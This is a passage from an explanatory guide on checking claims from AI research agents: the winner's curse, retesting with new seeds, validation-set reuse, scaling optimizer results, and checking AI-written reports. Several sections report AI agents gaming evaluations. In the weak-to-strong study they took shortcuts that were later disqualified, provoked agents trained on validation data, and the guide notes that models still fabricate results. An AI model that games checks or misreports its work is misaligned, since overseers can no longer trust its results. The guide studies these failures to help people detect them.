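The formula assumes that each variant has its own independent noise. Zhang and Zhao tested this assumption by recording the test score of every candidate in Orcetra's search. They compared the best test score with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have chosen. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy after 2 candidates, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80. The upper bound σ√(2 ln K), with σ as the sampling error of a single model's accuracy, was 1.30 points, about five times the difference after 80 candidates.

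The main reason is that all candidates faced the same test examples. An easy test set raises every score, so it doesn't help one candidate beat another. Only the examples on which candidates disagree affect the comparison. With 6,000 test examples and models that are 75% accurate, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points, so the difference between two models tested on separate sets would have a standard error of 0.79 points. If the models share a test set and exactly one of them is right on 4% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.26 points.

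Zhang and Zhao's bound compares the winner with an average candidate, while their measurement compares it with one that was already well chosen, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Their 0.27 also rests on 58 datasets, and only a minority of the searches reached 80 candidates. The bound is still a useful screen. A gain above it is unlikely to be due to selection alone, but a smaller gain needs a retest.

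Roth found larger gains from picking seeds. Reporting the best of 10 seeds instead of the average raised the AUC by 0.045 in one experiment. In another, the best of 10 seeds added 0.016 for random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, and the best of 100 added 0.026. Picking seeds added nothing for logistic regression, which reaches the same solution whatever the seed.

The effect was 0.059 on samples of 2,000 rows and 0.007 on samples of 5,000. Roth concludes that picking seeds exploits only noise in the test data, which shrinks as the data grow. That is probably right for these methods, but the drop is larger than this explanation predicts. Such noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, which would reduce 0.059 only to about 0.037. The larger samples also came from 152 datasets instead of 239, which may explain some of the drop.

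The conclusion does not apply to output (c), because changing a neural network's seed also changes its true loss, and a larger validation set does not remove that variation.

### Retesting the winner

New runs of the winner are free of the winner's curse, because they played no part in choosing it. The recipient has to decide how many to make. With n seeds for each optimizer, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A one-sided test at the 1% level accepts a gain only if the measured difference exceeds 2.33 standard errors, so it accepts a useless change once in a hundred tests. To detect a true gain δ in 80% of tests (a *power* of 80%), δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that limit. Therefore

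$$\delta = (2.33 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = 2\,(3.17)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 20\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a true gain as large as the seed noise, σ, takes about 20 seeds for each optimizer, or 22 if σ has to be estimated from the same runs. With 20 seeds each, two optimizers need 40 runs, which take three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes per run. Detecting a gain half as large takes 80 seeds for each optimizer. A true gain of 0.010 would be five times the noise, so a handful of runs would be enough to detect it, and most of those would be needed only to measure the noise.

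Testing all 100 variants this carefully would be wasteful. If none of them worked, testing each at the 1% level would lead to accepting at least one in 63% of searches. Testing each at the 0.01% level would reduce this to about 1%, but it would require 42 seeds for every variant and for the baseline, or 4,242 runs, which take 15 days. Running each variant once and then using 40 runs to retest the winner takes less than 12 hours.

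Retesting only the winner of a single round of runs can discard good ideas. If one of 100 variants has a true gain of one standard deviation and the others have none, it comes first only about 8% of the time. It is therefore better to retest several of the best variants, using a stricter significance level to account for the number retested.

Experienced competitors work in stages like these. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes trying each idea in a single run, which eliminates about a third of them as clearly harmful, and then testing the rest with eight runs. For eight runs, the noise in the loss is about 0.0014 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and djdumpling treats smaller effects as undetectable. If that figure is the uncertainty of an eight-run average, a change with no effect would beat an equally uncertain baseline by more than 0.0014 nats about one time in four. The threshold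 is therefore far too loose for accepting ideas, though it works well for dropping them early.

djdumpling also required each new architecture to give exactly the same output as the existing one before the first training step, usually by setting any new component to zero at the start. This makes a comparison easier to interpret, because a difference at step zero would reveal that the edit had changed something else by accident.

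The recipient needs new data as well as new seeds. If the agent got lucky with a seed and delivers that trained network, the network's loss may really be lower, and a held-out set will then confirm this, even though the optimizer is no better than before. Training with new seeds would reveal the mistake. If the agent instead chose settings that happen to suit the validation text, the advantage will reappear with every new seed as long as the recipient uses the same text, and only a held-out set will reveal the problem. To test a claim about the optimizer, the recipient should therefore train new networks and score them on text not used in the search. The recipient should look at the held-out result only once, because if the agent tries again after a disappointing result, the held-out set has become part of the search.

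Suppose 20 new runs of each optimizer, scored on held-out text, average 1.000 and 0.994. The standard error of the difference is 0.002 × √(2/20), or about 0.0006, which gives a 95% interval for the gain of roughly 0.005 to 0.007. The new optimizer is better under these conditions, by a little more than half the gain recorded in the log. Reporting the interval is more useful than calling the gain "significant" because the recipient can judge whether a gain of that size justifies switching.

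The interval should be computed from independent runs. Five-fold cross-validation, a common way to save data, splits the data into five parts and trains five models, each tested on a different part. Any two of these models share most of their training data, but the usual formula treats their scores as independent. Roth found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the score on separate held-out data in only about 55% of cases. Intervals that used the standard deviation of the five scores, without dividing it by √5, contained it in about 87%. Noise in the held-out score may explain part of the shortfall, but it can hardly explain a drop from 95% to 55%.

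### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how such a test works in practice. Entrants look for the fastest way to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a body of web text (Jordan, *Modded-NanoGPT*). METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

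The significance rule appears in *modded nanogpt*, a March 2025 copy of the project's page. Because results vary from run to run, entrants must submit enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss is at most 3.28. They may not alter the training or validation text. In a standard test of this kind, one divides the margin below the target by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{L}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

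Here L̄ is the average loss over n runs and s is their standard deviation. Suppose eight runs average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Then t is 3.03, just above the 3.00 needed for eight runs, and the entry passes. With only four runs and the same standard deviation, the average would have to be about 3.2768 or lower. An entrant can therefore either do more runs or train slightly longer to gain a safer margin.

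The fixed target limits the harm from a lucky record. If an entry passes although its true average is 3.2805, the next entrant still has to reach 3.28 rather than beat the lucky score. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest uses a moving target. According to *record submissions*, a guide to its rules, an entry must improve on the current leader by at least 0.005 nats and provide evidence at p < 0.01. The minimum gain keeps out trivial improvements, but a lucky score by the leader makes the contest harder for every later entrant. Karpathy's autoresearch loop also compares each attempt with the best score so far, but it requires no minimum gain or repeated runs. A later section describes what happens when a system does this for many generations.

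The speedrun's rule tests the loss but not the training time, which also varies and decides the ranking. The organisers once re-timed a record of 2.933 minutes under updated rules and got 2.997. The rule also does not account for how an entrant chose the variant to submit, possibly after trying dozens. If the submitted logs include the runs that made this variant look good, the p-value is too small. Submitting only runs made after the choice avoids this problem.

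Prime Intellect has run AI agents in this kind of contest, on a track that closely resembles the invented example. Everything is fixed except the optimizer and related settings, and the aim is to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. Entries must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking". The step count doesn't depend on how busy the machine is, but it favours optimizers whose steps are slow. To shorten training time, an agent would still have to measure minutes.

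### Reusing a selection set

All these entrants use the same validation text, and each learns from the scores of earlier attempts. The formula for the winner's curse assumes a set of variants chosen in advance. An agent that adapts its next attempt to the last score can overestimate the gain by more than the formula predicts.

If a test has 1,000 yes/no questions whose answers were set by coin flips, no model can truly do better than 50%. Suppose an agent submits 100 sets of random answers and sees the score of each. The best set will score about 54%. If the agent instead reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets, it will score about 60%. With 1,000 submissions, the best set will score about 55% and the majority answers about 79%. The agent can use the scores to infer many of the answers without ever seeing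 them, but on new questions both methods would score 50%.

A theorem that Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, credit to Dwork and others (2015) limits this damage. (Aaron Roth of this trio is not the Simon Roth who measured leakage.) Suppose the final model can depend on the selection set only through one of M possible messages, fixed in advance. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as an error rate, on n examples, the measured and true losses then differ by at most

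$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever message the search ends with. The reasoning is that M messages can lead to at most M models. Each model has only a tiny chance of a badly misleading score, and the sum of these chances is still small. The logarithm makes the bound useful, because squaring the number of possible messages increases the limit by a factor of at most 1.41.

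A leaderboard can keep M small by revealing less. As Bertran and colleagues describe it, Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard (2015) publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the best so far. This largely defeats the voting trick, because only about five of 100 random submissions would set a record, and the agent would learn almost nothing about the others.

Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that answers only "improved" or "not improved". With at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 examples, the theorem then guarantees with 95% confidence that the seventh record holder's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the first record holder, which doesn't depend on earlier answers, the margin is 2.4 points. These guarantees cover only losses with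 a fixed range, so they don't apply directly to bits per byte.

### Why research agents overfit so little

In practice, heavy reuse has done less harm than the voting trick suggests. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had used for years. Accuracy on the new ImageNet set was 11 to 14 points lower. Simon Roth reads this as evidence that repeated use had inflated the old scores. Bertran and colleagues point out that improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the drop. Their reading is more convincing, because if researchers had mainly been fitting the old test set, their later improvements should have disappeared on the new one. Accuracy may have dropped because the new images were harder.

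Bertran and colleagues propose that successful research strategies are easy to describe. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but the strategy it ends up with is typically a short list of familiar choices, such as an optimizer, a batch size and a number of layers. A short list can hold little information about the quirks of one validation set. The researchers tested this idea in two ways, using agents based on Claude Opus on eight tasks that included image recognition and language modelling.

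In the first experiment, an agent searched freely and saw its exact validation scores. Whenever it set a new record, another agent compressed the strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received only this message and the training data, with no access to the validation data, the original code or the log. For 38 of the 41 records, the fresh agent's model scored within 5% of the original on validation, or beat it. With an empty message, performance was only about as good as the first attempt's, so the 32 tokens carried useful information. One language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but at 8 tokens the message lost details such as the batch size, and performance fell sharply.

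In the second experiment, the searching agent received only the one-bit answers described above. On all eight tasks, it did as well on held-out data as an agent that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Most useful changes apparently helped enough that the agent did not need to know the size of the gain.

If this explanation is right, reproduction from a short message should fail when agents do overfit. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. The agents trained on these examples, and at 38 of 102 records their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on held-out data. Fresh agents given messages of up to 128 tokens reproduced none of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so a failed reproduction suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it.

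However, the provoked case is extreme, since training on the validation examples is closer to cheating than to gradual overuse. The theorem's bound is also loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. For messages of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 5,000 examples, it allows a gap of about 19 percentage points. Their case therefore rests mainly on the small gaps they observed. A language model may also have seen a public validation set during its own training, in which case a short message could lead it to recall far more than the message contains. Bertran and colleagues note that new datasets would test this more directly.

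For output (c), the main limitation is the 5% tolerance. On a loss of 1.000, it permits a difference of 0.05, five times the claimed gain, so a fresh agent could achieve none of the improvement and still count as having reproduced it. Short descriptions also don't protect against seed noise, because a useless optimizer with a lucky run is as easy to describe as a good one. The recipient can still use the idea with a finer measurement, by giving a fresh agent a one-line description of the new optimizer, having it train 20 networks with each optimizer, and comparing the averages on held-out text.

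## Deciding whether a design choice will hold in a larger model

Output (d) of the invented delivery is advice to use the new optimizer in a model with 50 billion parameters, 1,000 times as many as in the model the agent trained. Suppose the retest in the previous section confirmed that the new optimizer lowers the small model's loss from 1.000 to 0.994 bits per byte. That gain may still vanish or reverse in the large model. The problem of *scale transfer* is whether a result from small models or short runs still holds in larger models or longer runs.

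If two losses fall at slightly different rates as models grow, their order can reverse. Suppose no model can get below 0.5 bits per byte on this text, so the old optimizer's loss ends 0.500 above that floor and the new one's ends 0.494 above it. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the old optimizer's gap by 0.600 and the new one's by 0.603.

| Parameters | Loss, old optimizer | Loss, new optimizer | Gain |
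|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.0000 | 0.9940 | 0.0060 |
| 500 million | 0.8000 | 0.7979 | 0.0021 |
| 5 billion | 0.6800 | 0.6796 | 0.0004 |
| 50 billion | 0.6080 | 0.6083 | −0.0003 |

More runs at 50 million parameters would make the first row more precise, but they would reveal nothing about the other three.

Such a difference can have several causes. The change may fix a weakness that only small models have. A setting that discourages memorising may hurt a small model, which cannot memorise much anyway, and help a large one. The best learning rate also depends on model size, so a value that suits the new optimizer at 50 million parameters may be too high at 50 billion.

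### The cost of a direct test

Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the slopes. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6ND = 120N^2 \quad \text{if } D = 20N$$

A common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a language model on twenty tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio after a 2022 model. At this ratio, training a model with 100 million parameters takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training one with 100 billion takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, a million times as many. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the small model in 50 minutes and the large one in 95 years. A thousand such processors would train the large model in about five weeks, and comparing two designs at that size would take at least two such runs.

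Training compute grows with the square of model size, so training four models with 50 million, 160 million, 500 million and 1.6 billion parameters takes about 0.1% of the compute needed for one model with 50 billion. The largest of the four accounts for 90% of their combined compute.

In such a series, the recipient should tune the old optimizer as thoroughly as the new one and compare the two only at the end of training. The recipient can then fit a trend to the gains at the different sizes, state the range the comparison covered, and test again for any planned model outside that range.

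### Tuning the baseline as hard as the candidate

When a new optimizer is compared with an untuned baseline, the measured gain reflects the difference in tuning as well as the difference between the optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier claims of a speedup over AdamW. Eight of the claims are for a twofold speedup, meaning that AdamW would need twice as many tokens to reach the same loss. Several of the papers making these claims used the AdamW settings published for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate made it up to twice as fast, as large a gain as most of the papers had claimed for their new optimizers.

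Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so a shared value of 0.1 would favour AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters for AdamW. With five values of each, trying every combination would take 390,625 runs, or 3.7 years at five minutes per run. They instead changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. With five values of each, one pass takes 33 runs, or less than three hours for the agent's small model. In one example, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value) and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. The method can miss a better combination that requires changing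 two settings at once, but the recipient can apply it equally to both optimizers.

A comparison can be unfair even after careful tuning if something else in the experiment favours one side. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but Wen and colleagues found that the paper's code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW in models under 500 million parameters.

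The range of settings in the search can also determine which method performs better. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) repeated a well-known comparison on an image-recognition network. Ordinary gradient descent reached higher accuracy than Adam when the search covered only the learning rate, but the two were about equal when it also covered ε, a constant in Adam.

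The constant ε, which the earlier description of Adam left out, is part of the divisor in each step:

$$\text{step} = -\,\alpha\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose one parameter has a typical slope of 0.01 and another a slope of 0.0001. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam moves both by about α. With ε = 1, it moves them by about 0.0099α and 0.0001α, so the steps are nearly proportional to the slopes, as in gradient descent. A larger α makes up for the smaller steps. A search that includes large values of ε therefore lets Adam behave almost like gradient descent, so it cannot do much worse. The narrower search correctly showed that Adam with its usual ε was worse on this task, but it did not show that gradient descent is better than Adam in general.

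Repeating each run with new seeds would not have prevented the mistake. Cooper and colleagues point out that the differences in the first comparison were statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for random variation between seeds, not for the choice of search range. They propose a stricter standard based on an imaginary demon that chooses the ranges and seeds and may discard some of the logs. A conclusion is trustworthy only if the demon could not have produced the opposite one within a fixed amount of computing time. They prove that a version of random search meets this standard. The guarantee rules out contradictory conclusions but does not establish which algorithm is better.

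A recipient can apply the idea without the formal logic. The agent should report every hyperparameter range it searched, including those for the old optimizer. If the best learning rate is the highest one tried, a higher one may work better, so the search should continue. The recipient can then widen the old optimizer's ranges and check whether the new optimizer still performs better.

### Comparing at the end of training

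The learning rate usually shrinks towards zero in the last phase of a training run. Large steps make the parameters jump around a good solution, and smaller steps let them settle, so the loss often falls quickly in this phase. Some optimizers benefit more than others. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times, and that a weight decay that speeds up early progress can leave the model worse off at the end. They recommend comparing only finished runs. A long run stopped halfway is not equivalent to a finished run half as long, because its learning rate has not yet come down.

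Even finished runs can mislead if they are short. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 124 million parameters on between 1 and 16.8 billion tokens. In the shortest runs with small batches, six other optimizers beat AdamW, and D-Muon, a version of Muon, performed best. With more training, AdamW closed the gap with D-Muon, and AdEMAMix performed best.

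The shortest of those runs used about eight tokens per parameter. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the agent's five-minute runs on a model with 50 million parameters also process about eight tokens per parameter. The agent therefore searched at a run length where many optimizers look better than AdamW and some later lose their advantage.

Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, tested how well five-minute training runs predict longer ones. He trained 20 randomly chosen architectures on SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text, for five minutes and then for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If the losses are normally distributed, two architectures would keep their order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

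The p-value of 0.014 is good evidence that the correlation is above zero, but with only 20 architectures, the correlation's 95% interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.79. Wijaya concludes that five-minute runs can identify large improvements but cannot correctly rank similar designs. Part of the disagreement between the short and long runs may come from model size, since the architectures differed in depth and width, and a larger model completes fewer steps in five minutes. Even without scaling the models up, the short runs were a weak guide to the results of training 24 times as long.

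### Optimizers at several sizes

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, using between 20 and 160 tokens per parameter. They then trained AdamW and a few of the strongest alternatives at 1.2 billion parameters. To compute a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each size:

$$\hat{L}_N(D) = \alpha_N D^{-B_N} + \beta_N$$

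If a new optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

The best optimizers were those that use matrices. Muon, one of these, takes a layer's whole table of slopes and makes its main directions about equally strong, whereas AdamW rescales each parameter's slope separately. The highest speedup over the tuned AdamW was 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, falling to about 1.3 at the next two sizes and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, a simple variant of AdamW did as well as Muon, and the lower loss no longer helped on other tasks. The models trained on the most text averaged 67.15 with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon across ten benchmarks.

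These speedups are measured in tokens, not time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra computation of matrix-based optimizers below 10% per step. A step that takes 10% longer would cancel a 1.1x speedup, so these optimizers may save almost no time at 1.2 billion parameters.

More training data had the opposite effect from more parameters, and it also changed which optimizer did best. Muon did best with 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but at 160 it was overtaken by Soap and Kron, two other matrix-based optimizers. A single number for Muon's speedup would hide both effects.

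Wen and colleagues fitted trends for AdamW and Muon to 16 runs. The trends predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That model is nearly six times the size of the largest they tested, and a small error in either trend could reverse the prediction. Kimi K2, a large commercial model, was trained with a variant of Muon, which shows that the method works at scale. But without an equally well-tuned AdamW run for comparison, it does not show that Muon was faster.

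Semenov and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and got a different ranking. They tested 11 optimizers on models with up to 720 million parameters, training 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours. AdEMAMix and MARS, two variants of AdamW that reduce the noise in each step, were clearly the best at 720 million parameters, ahead of the matrix-based optimizers.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on batches of up to about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million. Small batches give noisier gradient estimates, which favours methods that average out noise. Semenov and colleagues' own results only partly support this explanation. Larger batches greatly improved some methods, but MARS was among them, and it still beat Muon at 720 million parameters with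 batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues' other explanation, that the larger models' settings were not tuned enough, may matter more at that size. Wen and colleagues used learning rates two to eight times as high for models of similar size, and gave Muon a separate learning rate for one part of the network.

Two careful teams with thousands of runs disagree about which optimizer is best, but both found tuned AdamW hard to beat by much. So if an agent claims a speedup after a single night's work, a large one deserves more suspicion than a small one.

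### What happened to agents' findings

The ten-week study by Safdar and Saadeldin contains three reversals. Their agent first worked on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a model of 5.8 million parameters. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and a model of 22 million parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy from each technique, in percentage points.

| Technique | CIFAR-10, 5.8 million parameters | CIFAR-100, 22 million parameters |
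|---|---|---|
| Mixup: training on blends of two images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing: aiming for slightly less than full certainty | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path: randomly skipping parts of the network | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three techniques make it harder for a model to memorise its training images. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many images. The second model was also almost four times as large. Both changes increase the risk of memorising, so the reversals are unsurprising in hindsight. Since the dataset and the model changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The figures also come from a single sequence of experiments by one agent, and a difference of 0.13 points is only 13 images in a test set of 10,000.

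The agent did not notice that its earlier decisions needed rechecking, and returned to them only after a person told it to retune the training recipe at the new scale. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the dataset and model size with every accepted change, and automatically retesting the most important changes when either differs.

Some gains depend on the rules of the task. The specialist agents of Ning and colleagues improved the starting scores on their three tasks by 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. The 38.7% gain was on the small language model, where the time saved by faster attention code let the agents raise the target from 12 training tokens per parameter to 130. This was sensible because the rules fixed the model's size. A developer who can choose the size might do better to use the time to train a larger model on less text per parameter. The 4.59% gain was in the time needed to train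 an image classifier, and part of it came from skipping accuracy checks used only for logging. Skipping them would save little in a long training run where such checks are rare.

Karpathy's own use of autoresearch is a more encouraging example. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), his agent spent about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small language-model project. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the validation loss. All of these carried over to a 24-layer model, where they cut the time to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Blockchain.News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026) traces these figures to Karpathy's post on Twitter.

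The 11% saving is evidence for the 20 changes as a group. A few of them could be useless or slightly harmful in the deeper model without cancelling the benefit of the rest, and only removing them one by one would show which. Nanochat widens its models as it deepens them, so doubling the number of layers gives roughly eight times as many parameters in those layers. This increase is a useful test of whether changes carry over to larger models, but advice (d) involves a factor of 1,000.

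### The weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic tried to carry an agent's finding much further, into the training of one of its commercial models. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from labels that a weaker model produced. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

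$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

(Jiaxin Wen of this team is not the Kaiyue Wen who compared optimizers.) If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a result of 70% gives a PGR of 0.5.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Both had to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and saw the test score of each, so the winner's curse may have raised that figure a little.

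Some agents found shortcuts in other datasets. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. Another ran the code in programming problems to see whether it worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. These shortcuts are an extreme failure of transfer because they rely on something that would be missing from the problem the method is supposed to solve.

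The researchers next applied the two best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, retuning only the hyperparameters. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline for programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on programming. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

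The gain from one of the agents' methods disappeared at production scale: when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues gives it a PGR of 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested at production scale.

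The tested method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong, then corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that their prompt was too simple, because it had the model choose A or B in a single token, and that letting it reason first might work better. It is still unclear from this one negative trial whether the method can scale.

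The failures on programming and on Sonnet 4 have a similar cause, because both methods needed informative guesses from the strong model. A recipient could measure how informative the guesses are before running the full test. Asking a large model for its preferences on a thousand examples takes far less compute than training it. For other design choices too, if an agent can name the condition that its improvement depends on, the recipient can often check that condition in the large model first. Anthropic also suggests letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search, so that they discard methods that work on only one.

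### What theory can predict

Despite all these failures, some design choices change predictably with model size. Large developers calculate the learning rate for each new model from smaller models, and for some settings there is a theory of how to do this.

The theory called maximal update parametrization, or muP, comes from a series of papers by Greg Yang and others. Its main rule follows from a short calculation. One output of a layer is a sum over n inputs, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where n is the layer's width. A step of Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, in directions that tend to push y the same way. The changes therefore add up:

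$$\Delta y \approx \eta\,(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|) \;\propto\; \eta\, n$$

If the inputs are about 1 in size, n is 512 and η is 0.001, one step changes y by about 0.5. In a layer 32 times as wide, the same learning rate would change y by about 16, which could wreck the model. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the change back to about 0.5. Widening every layer by 32 gives about 1,000 times as many parameters, which is the factor in advice (d).

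The random starting weights should shrink by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, because their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of n. With these rules and similar ones for the first and last layers, the best learning rate for a narrow model should, after rescaling, also be close to the best for a wide one, so a developer can tune it on the small model.

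The calculation assumes that only the width changes, so changes in depth, batch size or training length need further rules or experiments. It also assumes that the optimizer takes steps like Adam's. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slopes, and Muon adjusts whole tables of slopes, so each needs its own rule. Before using muP with the agent's new optimizer, someone would have to work out how large that optimizer's steps are in a wider layer.

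A second approach is to fit a formula to settings that worked at small sizes. Wen and colleagues did this for each hyperparameter h whose best value changed with the number of parameters N or tokens D:

$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

They fitted the four constants to 12 combinations of model size and data. To test the formula, they ran a full search over AdamW's settings at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found in the search. This is strong evidence that the formula holds for a small increase in size, since the test model was only 2.3 times as large as the largest one used in the fit.

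Scaling laws predict the final loss of a single training recipe. Predicting which of two recipes will be better is harder, because the difference between their losses may be smaller than the error in either prediction.

| Choice | How to predict it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and starting weights in a wider model | muP | The architecture, data and type of optimizer stay the same |
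| Learning rate, warm-up or batch size with more parameters and data | A formula fitted to tuned smaller models | The optimizer stays the same, and the target is not far beyond the fitted range |
| Final loss of one recipe | A scaling law fitted at several sizes | The recipe is well tuned at every size, and the data do not change |
| The better of two optimizers or architectures | The difference between two scaling laws | The difference exceeds the errors of both fits |
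| Techniques against memorising, such as mixup | No general rule | A new test whenever the data or model size changes |

Theory therefore helps most with making the comparison fair. The recipient can use it to choose good settings for the old and new optimizers at each model size, but not to predict which optimizer will perform better.

### Fitting the trend for advice (d)

Suppose the recipient has tuned both optimizers at all four sizes in the series and trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. The gains, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.006, 0.005, 0.004 and 0.003 bits per byte. Each model is about 3.2 times as large as the one before, and the target of 50 billion parameters is three more such steps beyond the largest.

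If the gain keeps falling by 0.001 per step, it will be zero at 50 billion. But it may instead shrink by the same proportion each step. If it halves every three steps, the gains so far would be 0.006, 0.0048, 0.0038 and 0.003, which the measurements can hardly distinguish from the straight line, and a gain of 0.0015 would remain at 50 billion.

Testing at one more model size would not settle the matter. At 5 billion parameters the two forecasts are 0.0020 and 0.0024. If the seed noise is still 0.002, detecting this difference of 0.0004 would take about 500 runs of each optimizer, by the formula in the previous section. Each run uses 1% of the compute needed to train the large model, so all 1,000 runs would use about ten times that compute.

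The likely gain is therefore between zero and 0.0015, and the new optimizer could still do worse than the old one if the trend changes. Trying it may be reasonable if it needs no extra memory or time and has run stably at every size tested. If it makes each step 10% slower, the old one is the better choice.

Either way, the recipient should replace advice (d) with a claim that the evidence supports. That claim is that on this dataset, at 20 tokens per parameter and with both optimizers tuned, the new optimizer lowers the loss by 0.006 at 50 million parameters and by 0.003 at 1.6 billion. Anyone who later wants to use it with eight times as much text per parameter, a much larger batch or a new architecture would then know that nobody has tested it under those conditions.

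## Checking a research report written by an AI system

Output (e) of the invented delivery is a written report in which the agent describes its runs, gives the drop in validation loss from 1.000 to 0.990 bits per byte, and explains that the new optimizer works because it damps the noisiest directions in each step. The recipient has to check whether the agent ran the experiment as described, whether the numbers in the text match the logs, and whether the explanation follows from those numbers. A computer can do most of the checking of the runs and the numbers, but judging the explanation still takes someone who understands the subject.

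AI systems can now write research reports cheaply and quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that writes papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It also reports that even the best language models still fabricate results.

### Re-running the experiment and tracing the numbers

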